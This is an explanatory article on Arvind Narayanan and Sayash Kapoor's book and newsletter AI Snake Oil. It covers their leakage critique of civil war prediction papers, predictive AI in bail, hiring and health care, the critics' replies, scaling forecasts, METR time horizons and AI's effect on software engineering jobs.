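# AI Snake Oil: the book and newsletter by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor

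## The book, the newsletter and how they came about

*AI Snake Oil* is a 2024 book by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about which kinds of artificial intelligence work and which do not. Their accompanying newsletter had the same name until September 2025. "Snake oil" is an American phrase for worthless medicine sold as a cure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "AI" is a loose label for technologies with little in common. In their view, software that predicts what a person will do mostly fails, while chatbots and image generators are useful but immature. They also think the popular case that AI may wipe out humanity is poorly argued.

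Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In earlier research, he showed how to recover people's identities from supposedly anonymous data and measured how websites track their visitors. Before coming to Princeton for a doctorate, Kapoor was a software engineer at Facebook, where he helped build AI for content moderation.

### The 2019 talk and the course on prediction

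The book grew out of *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk Narayanan gave at MIT in 2019. He opened with hiring software that scores job candidates on their body language and speech patterns in a thirty-second video, ignoring what they say. He called it "an elaborate random number generator". He suggested that employers buy such products because some AI has made real and famous progress, such as AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Companies then put the same label on tools that have nothing in common with AlphaGo.

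Narayanan sorted applications by the kind of task. Perception tasks, such as recognising a song or telling whether two photographs show the same person, have right answers to learn from, so accuracy improves with more data and computing power. Spam filtering, essay grading and hate speech detection automate judgment, and some error is inevitable because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. He called the prediction of social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious". His key claim was that AI is not substantially better at this than a manual score based on a few facts about the person. He said the claim was falsifiable and that contrary evidence would change his mind.

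Narayanan put the slides online on 19 November 2019. According to an early post in AI Snake Oil, people downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and his tweets about them drew two million views. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough to fill a book.

In the autumn of 2020 Narayanan taught a graduate course at Princeton with the sociologist Matthew Salganik, and Kapoor enrolled. In *Limits to prediction*, a note to students before the first class, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) asked whether everything is predictable given enough data and powerful algorithms, and warned that they did not agree on every point. The class worked through research on more than a dozen subjects, including life trajectories, wars, weather and disease outbreaks. In almost every attempt to predict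 the social world, forecasters had run into strong limits, and the choice of method made little difference. The one exception was civil war. Political scientists were reporting that machine learning predicted it far better than older statistical methods did, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to know why.

### The civil war papers

The older method, logistic regression, assigns a single weight to each factor, such as a country's income or population, and combines the weighted factors into a probability. The newer papers used methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and can pick up irregular patterns that a regression misses.

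In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) searched the field systematically. Out of 124 papers, they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, that tested their predictions on separate data, and that shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, and in each case the error was leakage. These four papers, all published in leading journals, were the only ones of the 12 that claimed machine learning outperformed logistic regression.

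Researchers who build a predictive model normally train it on one part of their data and test it on the other, which stands in for new cases. In its simplest form, leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training, so the test score overstates how well the model would do in real use. In a 2023 newsletter post, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the authors compared it to giving away the answers before an exam. Their formal definition is wider and covers any spurious link between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. For instance, one study of high blood pressure included among its inputs whether the patient was taking drugs for the condition.

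The preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) shows the inflation with a small simulation. It uses 2,000 invented cases, half of them war and half peace, with one input called "gdp". The input's values follow a bell curve centred on 0 for peace and the same curve centred on 1 for war. The curves overlap so much that even the best possible rule, guessing war whenever the value exceeds 0.5, is right only about 69 percent of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan then delete 95 percent of the values. An honest forecaster now has to guess at random for most cases and will be right about 51 percent of the time.

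But suppose the researcher first fills in the gaps in the training and test data together, with a program that uses the outcome to pick plausible values. The program then fills in values typical of war or peace depending on the outcome of each case, so the column now indicates the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan ran the simulation 100 times at each level of missing data, and the measured accuracy rose as more data went missing.

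David Muchlinski and colleagues had made this mistake in a 2016 paper. More than 95 percent of the values in their test set were missing, which they did not report, and 70 of their 90 variables had no test values. The variable that mattered most to their random forest was agricultural exports as a share of GDP. In the original data, its values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the values that the program filled in fell into two separate clusters. The leakage helped the random forest more than the older logistic regression, because a random forest can learn that peace falls within a narrow band of values, while a logistic regression's prediction can only rise or only fall as a variable grows. Two published critiques of the paper had missed the error, and it remained in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues revised in response.

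Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) had the same problem because they reused the filled-in dataset. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different error by giving their models inputs that encode the outcome, such as a count of civil wars in progress. They also compared their models with a weak baseline, the rule "always predict peace". The rule "same as last year" is right 97.5 percent of the time on their data, and no corrected model beat it.

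The table gives the scores before and after correction. For the first three papers, the measure is the "area under the curve", the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen war case above a randomly chosen peace case (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect). For the last paper, it is accuracy.

| Paper | Leading machine learning model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
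|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

In the corrected figures, the more complex models lose their advantage, but the decades-old regressions still score around 0.8 on two of the datasets. That is far better than chance, so the figures do not show that civil war is unpredictable. The 0.64 in the first row deserves little weight because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves caution, a test set that is 95 percent empty is a poor test however carefully the gaps are filled. Nine of the 12 papers also reported no significance test or margin of error when they compared models. One of them tested its model on only 11 outbreaks of war, and its score of 0.85 was compatible with anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

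Leakage also affects fields other than civil war research. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields in which other researchers had documented leakage, covering 294 affected papers, down from 329 in the preprint. By May 2024 the running list on the project's page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The true number is probably higher, since most reviewers read only the text of a paper, and none of the civil war errors was visible without the code. The evidence in an affected paper falls short of what was claimed for it, though the claim may still be true. Narayanan acknowledges several such failures in his own applied work.

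The episode mattered for the future book because it removed the one apparent exception to the limits the class had found. Narayanan and Kapoor also learned from it to distrust peer-reviewed results as well as sales brochures. Other scholars had cited the flawed papers hundreds of times.

### Definitions and structure

Narayanan and Kapoor launched the newsletter in August 2022, as they began writing the book. They submitted a first manuscript in September 2023 and the final version in January 2024, after six peer reviewers sent more than 30 pages of comments.

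*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) opens by imagining a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers ask their dealers when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters profit from the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the term "artificial intelligence" is used just as loosely. ChatGPT has little in common with the software a bank uses to assess a loan applicant, so the success of one is not evidence that the other works.

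The snake oil comparison fits the uses of AI better than it fits how AI works. *A sneak peek into the book*, an early newsletter post, discusses the image generator DALL-E 2 alongside COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that both learn patterns from data, but stressed that their tasks differ. A system that transcribes speech can learn from correct answers, while a prediction about a person concerns something that has not happened yet.

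*Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024) reprints the definition of AI snake oil from the book's introduction: "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised." A test can show that a tool does not work as advertised, but claiming that it cannot requires an argument that no later version will do better. Narayanan and Kapoor tend to soften that claim, and in an interview for Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan said "probably can't". Because the definition includes "as advertised", a tool that finds rough statistical patterns may have some use and still be snake oil if the seller promises much more. The definition excludes AI that works well but does harm, such as face recognition for mass surveillance, though Narayanan and Kapoor discuss it.

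Three kinds of AI get separate treatment in the book:

- Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code. The authors call its progress "genuine and remarkable" and the products unreliable and easy to misuse.
- Predictive AI forecasts the future to guide a decision in the present. The introduction illustrates this with machinery that may break down as well as with job applicants, but in the *FAQ about the book and our writing process* of October 2024 the authors reserve the term for decisions about people. That narrower class is the target of their claim that predictive AI does not work and probably never will.
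- Content moderation is the policing of posts on social media, a case of what Narayanan's talk had called automating judgment. AI can learn where a platform draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable posts, but people still have to decide where the line should go.

After the introduction, two chapters cover the failures of predictive AI and why the future is hard to predict. The next three cover the history of generative AI, existential risk and content moderation, and the last two are about why myths about AI persist and what to do about them.

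### Publication and renaming

Princeton University Press published the book on 24 September 2024. It had sold about 8,000 copies when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their FAQ about a week later. *Nature* put it among its ten best books of 2024, and Bloomberg and Forbes included it in their year-end lists. The paperback followed on 23 September 2025, with a new preface and epilogue.

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. On 9 September 2025 they renamed the newsletter after the essay. In the announcement, they said the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done, and they took this as a signal to write more about the medium-term future, whereas the *AI Snake Oil* project had dealt with the present and near term. The newsletter had over 61,000 subscribers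 while it was still called *AI Snake Oil*, and more than 90,000 readers in 2026, according to Narayanan's Princeton home page. The two are expanding the essay into their next book, planned for 2027.

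## Predictive AI in courts, hiring and health care

Narayanan and Kapoor made the scholarly case against predictive AI a year before the book came out, in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which they wrote with Wang and other colleagues (2023). The paper examines decisions about individuals that are based on machine-learning forecasts. Its definition of predictive optimization excludes software that sends police to areas, not to specific people, and automated essay graders, which imitate past human graders rather than make forecasts.

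The team read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", and found 47 applications. They chose eight for close study because they informed serious decisions, were widely used and had enough documentation to examine. These include tools for picking families for child abuse investigations, predicting which students will drop out, and looking for Facebook users at risk of suicide. The team then checked each application for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every application. They concluded that such software should be considered illegitimate until its developer justifies it.

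The full grid is weaker evidence than it looks. The team drew the seven flaws from past controversies, many of them about these same tools, so a good fit was likely. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which can include findings about a similar product or the team's own reasoning. Some flaws, such as the risk that people will game the score, also affect any human procedure for choosing between people. How serious the flaws are depends on the case.

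### Courts

Northpointe's COMPAS scores defendants' risk of committing a crime or missing a court date. It uses 137 inputs, including whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal", a question defendants have reason to answer falsely. Wang and colleagues cite Dressel and Farid, who found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted as accurately as COMPAS did. A formula with two inputs, age and prior offences, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS.

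Given one defendant whom police will rearrest and one whom they will not, COMPAS scores the first higher 64 percent of the time. This figure is the AUC, the "area under the curve" from the civil war table. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result only slightly better than a coin flip. Collins (2026), who writes on behavioural economics and data science, finds that description "kind of ridiculous" for a tool that ranks almost two pairs in three correctly, in a review titled *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*.

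The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. Northpointe could answer that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true, and when the groups' rearrest rates differ, they usually have to be. Let p be the share of a group whom police later rearrest, t the share of those people whom the tool flags, and v the tool's precision, the share of flagged people whom police do rearrest. The false positive rate, meaning the share of the other people whom the tool flags anyway, is then

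t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If t and v are the same for both groups, the group with the higher p has the higher false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and police will rearrest 500 of the first and 300 of the second. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, or 40 percent of the 500 who are not rearrested. In the second, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, or 17 percent of the 700 who are not rearrested. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent at the same precision would require the tool to catch only about a quarter of that group's future rearrests instead of 60 percent.

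Collins complains that the book reports ProPublica's finding without this explanation. Wang and colleagues do give it, and they conclude that no technical fix can make such a tool fair in every sense. Collins concludes instead that human judges face the same trade-off, and that a formula at least lets the public choose which kind of fairness it wants. But the rearrest rates in the calculation are doubtful. Developers want to predict crime but can only measure arrests, and heavier policing of Black people probably inflates their rearrest rates.

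Some courts have used the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, on populations that differ from the one it was built on. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the thresholds for "high risk" were far too low and courts detained too many people.

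Even an accurate risk score can lead to a bad decision. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail makes reoffending more likely and that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances. A risk score draws attention to detention and away from cheaper remedies like reminders.

The record of these tools is still better than the book implies. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose provisional author list includes Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses New Jersey. The state almost abolished cash bail in 2017 and required judges to consider a risk assessment. The jail population fell, though its racial make-up did not change. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the tool, because it was introduced with other reforms.

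### Hiring

HireVue sells employers automated assessments of job applicants, including video interviews. Its reported AUC ranges from 0.68 to 0.81 depending on the industry, which is higher than that of COMPAS. It predicts outcomes such as sales figures, whether flight attendants stay for a year, and clients' ratings of tutors. These are only part of doing a job well. For example, a salesperson with high sales may also drive away colleagues.

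HireVue builds a custom model from data on about 400 people who already hold the job, so the model has no information on how rejected applicants would have done. Outsiders could not easily check the company's figures. HireVue released an audit in 2020, but readers first had to agree not to quote or share it. In 2021, after public criticism, the company stopped analysing applicants' faces. An AUC of 0.81 would be an achievement if it held up among actual applicants, but HireVue has published too little to show whether it does.

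Wang and colleagues also cite a report that candidates in automated video interviews scored higher when they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, University of Toronto psychologist Inzlicht replies that people fall for the same tricks. A friend of Inzlicht's with perfect eyesight wore fake glasses to an interview to look smarter. The reply is fair for any single interview, but it does less to address Narayanan and Kapoor's worry in the book that many employers may buy the same product. An applicant rejected by one interviewer can try elsewhere, but a shared program would repeat its mistake at every firm that used it.

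In *Mobley v. Workday*, the main American lawsuit over hiring software, applicants allege that Workday's screening features discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss the claims. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes, which could include millions of applicants. Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and it argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing date is 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

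A ruling against Workday would not show that its software predicts badly. One of the disputed features compares a résumé with a job posting, which is not a forecast under the definition Wang and colleagues use. The case may still decide whether the vendor or the employer is responsible for a screening tool's effects. Connecticut has already settled part of that question, as Mills reports that employers there have been barred since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

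### Health care

Epic, one of the largest American health technology companies, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool. In 2021 outside researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the tool raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

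Sepsis may still be predictable despite Epic's failure. Liu and colleagues cite another early-warning system that increased treatment and a third whose introduction coincided with a fall in deaths, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. One of these two systems also worked at a second location. If similar software works in some hospitals and fails in others, a verdict on the whole category overlooks differences in product quality and in fit with the hospital.

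Health systems used Optum's ImpactPro to choose patients for extra care. It ranked patients by their predicted medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the software underrated their needs. Inzlicht rightly points out that the researchers who found this bias also largely removed it by changing what the algorithm predicted, and that a doctor's bias is hard to remove. Wang and colleagues describe the seven flaws as hard to fix by redesign, but in this case a redesign largely fixed one of them.

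The book's opening example of predictive AI is software that estimates how long a patient will need care, used by insurers in Medicare, the American health programme for people over 65. The software predicted that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave in 17 days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying. Creative Good's *Predictive AI is everywhere, and it doesn't work* (2024) repeats another example from the book, in which the insurer UnitedHealth forced employees to agree with the software's decisions.

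These single cases do not show how often the estimates are wrong. A forecast can be right on average and still be badly wrong about one patient. The harm came from treating an estimate as a deadline and giving nobody the authority to overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that insurers had a legitimate reason to want some check on nursing homes, which earn more the longer a patient stays.

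### How much is predictable

Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence about prediction itself, as well as about faulty products, to support their claim that predictive AI will probably never work. Their main evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest led by Salganik, who had taught the Princeton course with Narayanan. Salganik and his colleagues gave 160 teams detailed data from a long-running study of American children and asked them to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the main carer would take part in job training.

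The contest scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that they account for. Guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These scores were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model with a few variables. Narayanan and Kapoor again compare the result to a coin flip.

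Collins shows why that comparison is misleading. The square root of R² gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so an R² of 0.2 means a correlation of about 0.45. Suppose a school can help a tenth of its students and wants to reach the tenth who most need it. Using the model, it would reach nearly 30 percent of the students in need, compared with 10 percent if it chose at random.

The figure follows from a formula in Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. If predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, the share of needy people found is

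V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β.

Here α is the share of people the institution can screen, β the share in need, and ρ the correlation. Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both cut-offs. With α and β both at 0.1 and ρ at 0.45, Φ₂ is about 0.029, so V is about 29 percent.

The results are much the same with real data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model on German employment records to predict how long people would stay out of work, and its R² was only 0.15. The tenth of jobseekers predicted to be out of work longest still included 28 percent of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year, and the top quarter included 56 percent. Collins notes that three of the four Fragile Families outcomes with an R² of 0.05 were yes-or-no events, for which R² tends to be low even when a model ranks people fairly well.

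So weak predictions can be useful, but whether they are good enough depends on what happens to the people the model gets wrong. In the school example, about 70 percent of the students the model picks are not among the neediest tenth. If the programme offers tutoring, those students get lessons that others needed more. If a court used an equally accurate model to decide whom to jail, about 70 percent of the people it jailed would be the wrong ones. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues limit their analysis to programmes in which a false alarm does no harm.

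As a medical example of the harm, Wang and colleagues cite another team's proposal to use predicted deaths to decide which Medicare patients should have hip or knee replacements. Replacing the riskiest tenth of recipients with healthier candidates would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation averted.

Another finding from the German study supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A decision tree four questions deep, simple enough to print on one sheet, identified nearly as many of the long-term unemployed as the complex model, with a loss of 1 to 8 percent. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared what an agency gains from screening slightly more people with what it gains from improving its predictions by the same amount. At the accuracy typical of such programmes, screening more people usually helps more.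 Better prediction helps most when an agency can barely predict at all or already predicts almost perfectly. Costs can change which option is better, since caseworkers may be more expensive than software.

### People, formulas and lotteries

The main objection from Collins, Inzlicht and the economist Jason Furman is that, without software, a person with limited time, limited information and biases would still have to decide who gets bail or a job. In his November 2024 Goodreads review of the book, Furman says that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise bail algorithms without engaging with research on how these can improve on judges, and calls the pair "overly fatalistic about prediction".

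A long research record supports the reviewers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces this research to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. Of the men his method marked as likely to violate parole, 51 percent did. The figures for two prison psychiatrists, who were free to answer "uncertain", were 30 and 51 percent. A later review of 136 comparisons found that formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 46 percent, about equal in 48 percent and clearly worse in under 6 percent.

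Recht explains why formulas consistently beat experts. The comparisons give both the same recorded facts and score them by their average success. Among people with identical recorded facts, the prediction with the best average depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A formula can estimate that rate from past cases, so it is hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past. The Public Safety Assessment had problems where that condition did not hold. An expert may notice something the records leave out, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home, but such insights raise the expert's average only if they are right often enough.

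This evidence supports formulas over intuition, even formulas as simple as Burgess's, which needed only addition. But it gives no reason to prefer COMPAS to a rule based on age and prior offences. Collins thinks the book should have recommended such rules, which are transparent and free. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing complex models with simple ones, or using predictions to set broad categories that the public can debate, much as American states gave older people early access to Covid vaccines. The two sides disagree less on this question than their language suggests. If a two-input rule is worth using, then prediction works to a useful degree. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence only against the claim that expensive AI adds much to it.

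Their more unusual proposal is the partial lottery, a random draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They recommend it for scarce goods such as college places and research grants, where nobody can reliably rank the qualified candidates. Inzlicht objects by imagining a parole board drawing names from a hat. He concedes in a footnote that the draw would follow an initial selection, but adds that even this selection requires some ability to predict. Wang and colleagues say that lotteries may not suit bail, where equal treatment matters more, so they have no lottery to offer the courts, where they criticize prediction most severely.

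They also want to shift the burden of proof to developers, so that critics of a tool no longer have to prove harm each time. The newsletter post *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* lists 27 questions that a developer should be able to answer before anyone uses its product. But the existing human procedure faces no such test, so a flawed tool could be rejected in favor of a worse procedure. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

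Liu and colleagues side more with the critics. They argue that institutions should compare a tool with what they would do without it, and measure its effects on people's lives as well as its accuracy. A risk score estimates what will happen to a person if nobody intervenes, but an institution offering help often needs to know how much that help would change the outcome. For example, a student who is about to move to another city may be very likely to drop out regardless of any advice.

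Programmes that use student data to help students graduate have had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin gave schools dropout predictions for a decade with little guidance on how to act on them, and an observational study found little or no effect.

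## Generative AI, the buyers of AI and the book's political critics

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less critical of generative AI than of the software that courts and insurers use for prediction. They are enthusiastic users of chatbots and think most knowledge workers could benefit from them. Their main complaint is that chatbots are unreliable because of how they work. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In training it forms internal representations of language and the world, so it can use grammar that nobody programmed into it. But it learns to produce text that sounds natural, and a false sentence can sound as natural as a true one. Narayanan and Kapoor call the output "automated bullshit", meaning speech intended to persuade with no regard for the truth. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a critical review of the book, cites the well-known example of Google's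 AI-generated advice to eat one rock a day and put glue on pizza.

The book traces these systems back to 1943, when researchers first described a nerve cell in simple mathematical terms. Frank Rosenblatt's team built an artificial version, the Perceptron, in the late 1950s, and it learned to recognise patterns. Researchers turned to hand-written logical rules in the 1970s, returned to neural networks in the 1980s after finding a way to train networks with several layers, and left them again in the 1990s for methods that ran on cheaper hardware. Interest revived in 2012, when a many-layered network called AlexNet won a contest to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection gathered from the web. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute these swings mostly to the field's habits. Excited researchers attract funders, peer reviewers discourage work on unfashionable methods, and disappointment then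 brings an "AI winter", when funding dries up.

Some of the harms the book describes come from misuse. Most deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, are pornography made without their consent. Other harms come from how companies build the products. They trained image generators on artists' work without permission or payment. They also rely on thousands of people who label data and review violent or hateful material for very low pay, and some labelling firms recruit prisoners and people in refugee camps. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that these workers may need something like the labour movement that grew out of the Industrial Revolution.

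The chapter on content moderation argues that better software cannot settle which posts a platform should allow, because that is a question of values. A platform can train a program on posts that its staff have allowed or deleted, and the program will apply the same line to new posts, though it often misreads context. But those past decisions show only where the company drew the line before. The question is harder because platforms serve at once as entertainment, a way to keep up with friends and a public square. *Review of AI Snake Oil* (Boulter, 2026) highlights the chapter's point that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules, so recommendation software promotes much of the material that moderation software is meant to catch.

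### The scaling essays and METR's time horizons

In *AI scaling myths* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the book defines as AI that can do most economically relevant tasks as well as any human. In June 2024, many people in the industry expected ever larger models to lead to AGI. The so-called scaling laws describe how a model gets better at predicting the next word as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Users care about new abilities, and no law determines which ones the next increase will bring.

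Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data. If so, more data would stop helping once it stopped adding new tasks. Developers were also running short of good text. Transcribing all 150 billion minutes of video on YouTube would yield much less than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Meta had already used to train its Llama 3 model, because most of the videos contain little usable speech. They doubted that AI-generated text could fill the gap. They thought Go, which programs had learned by playing against themselves, was a special case, though code might be another. They allowed that models might be scaled up another hundredfold or no further.

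By December 2024, news reports had revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare model scaling dead. They also examined inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers, for instance by having it reason at length first. They expected this to bring rapid gains in the short term, mainly in coding, mathematics and other work with clear right answers, and saw little prospect of gains in writing or translation. Reasoning models were still poor at running agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps using other software. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38 percent with an ordinary model and 24 percent with OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model. Narayanan and colleagues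 thought this weakness looked fairly easy to fix.

A short calculation shows why right answers matter so much. Suppose a model keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. Each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With a perfect checker, f is zero and every accepted answer is right. With f at 5 percent, an accepted answer is right 69 percent of the time on a problem the model solves once in ten attempts, but only 17 percent of the time on a problem it solves once in a hundred. Extra attempts do not improve either figure. They mostly add accepted answers to the harder problems, where those answers are least likely to be right. In tests on coding tasks, the authors found that results could start to decline after about ten attempts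 when the checker was slightly imperfect.

The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, and estimates a model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements had shown the horizon doubling every four months, which is an eightfold rise each year. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some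 abilities were still growing exponentially.

On METR's measure, extending the trend would have been a better guide than dismissing it, as the June 2024 essay did under the heading "Trend extrapolation is baseless speculation". The essay was right that a trend line doesn't show in advance when it will flatten, but this one had not flattened by late 2026. The narrower claim about scaling alone was never cleanly tested, because developers added reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to their larger training runs. The December essay was more accurate. Progress was fast where Narayanan and colleagues expected it to be, and agents improved once developers trained models to use tools.

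Statisticians have questioned how much the horizons mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the part of the trend within that range, but not the gains on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

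A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR itself cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

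METR's new tests also include work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said this did not surprise him. The gap between models and people fits the December 2024 forecast, but it may be closing. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those from a year earlier clearly below it.

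### Software engineers

In the December essay, Narayanan and colleagues also claimed that better models have very little immediate effect on society, because companies take years to build good products and customers take longer to adopt them. They thought it might take a decade or more to make full use of existing AI. Programmers adopted it faster than that. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe adoption in software engineering as exceptionally rapid, and they now base their argument on what happened to jobs afterwards.

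Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into three layers, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it and answer for the result. AI has compressed the middle layer. A study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub found that AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Even before AI agents, studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will keep doing the outer layers however capable the models become, partly because societies can insist through law and professional norms that a person remains accountable.

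They also examined claims that AI was causing layoffs. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks employers to say on mass layoff notices whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The count is probably low because companies have little reason to volunteer this on an official form, but the same executives readily credited AI when talking to investors. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 percent had made them because of AI they had already introduced.

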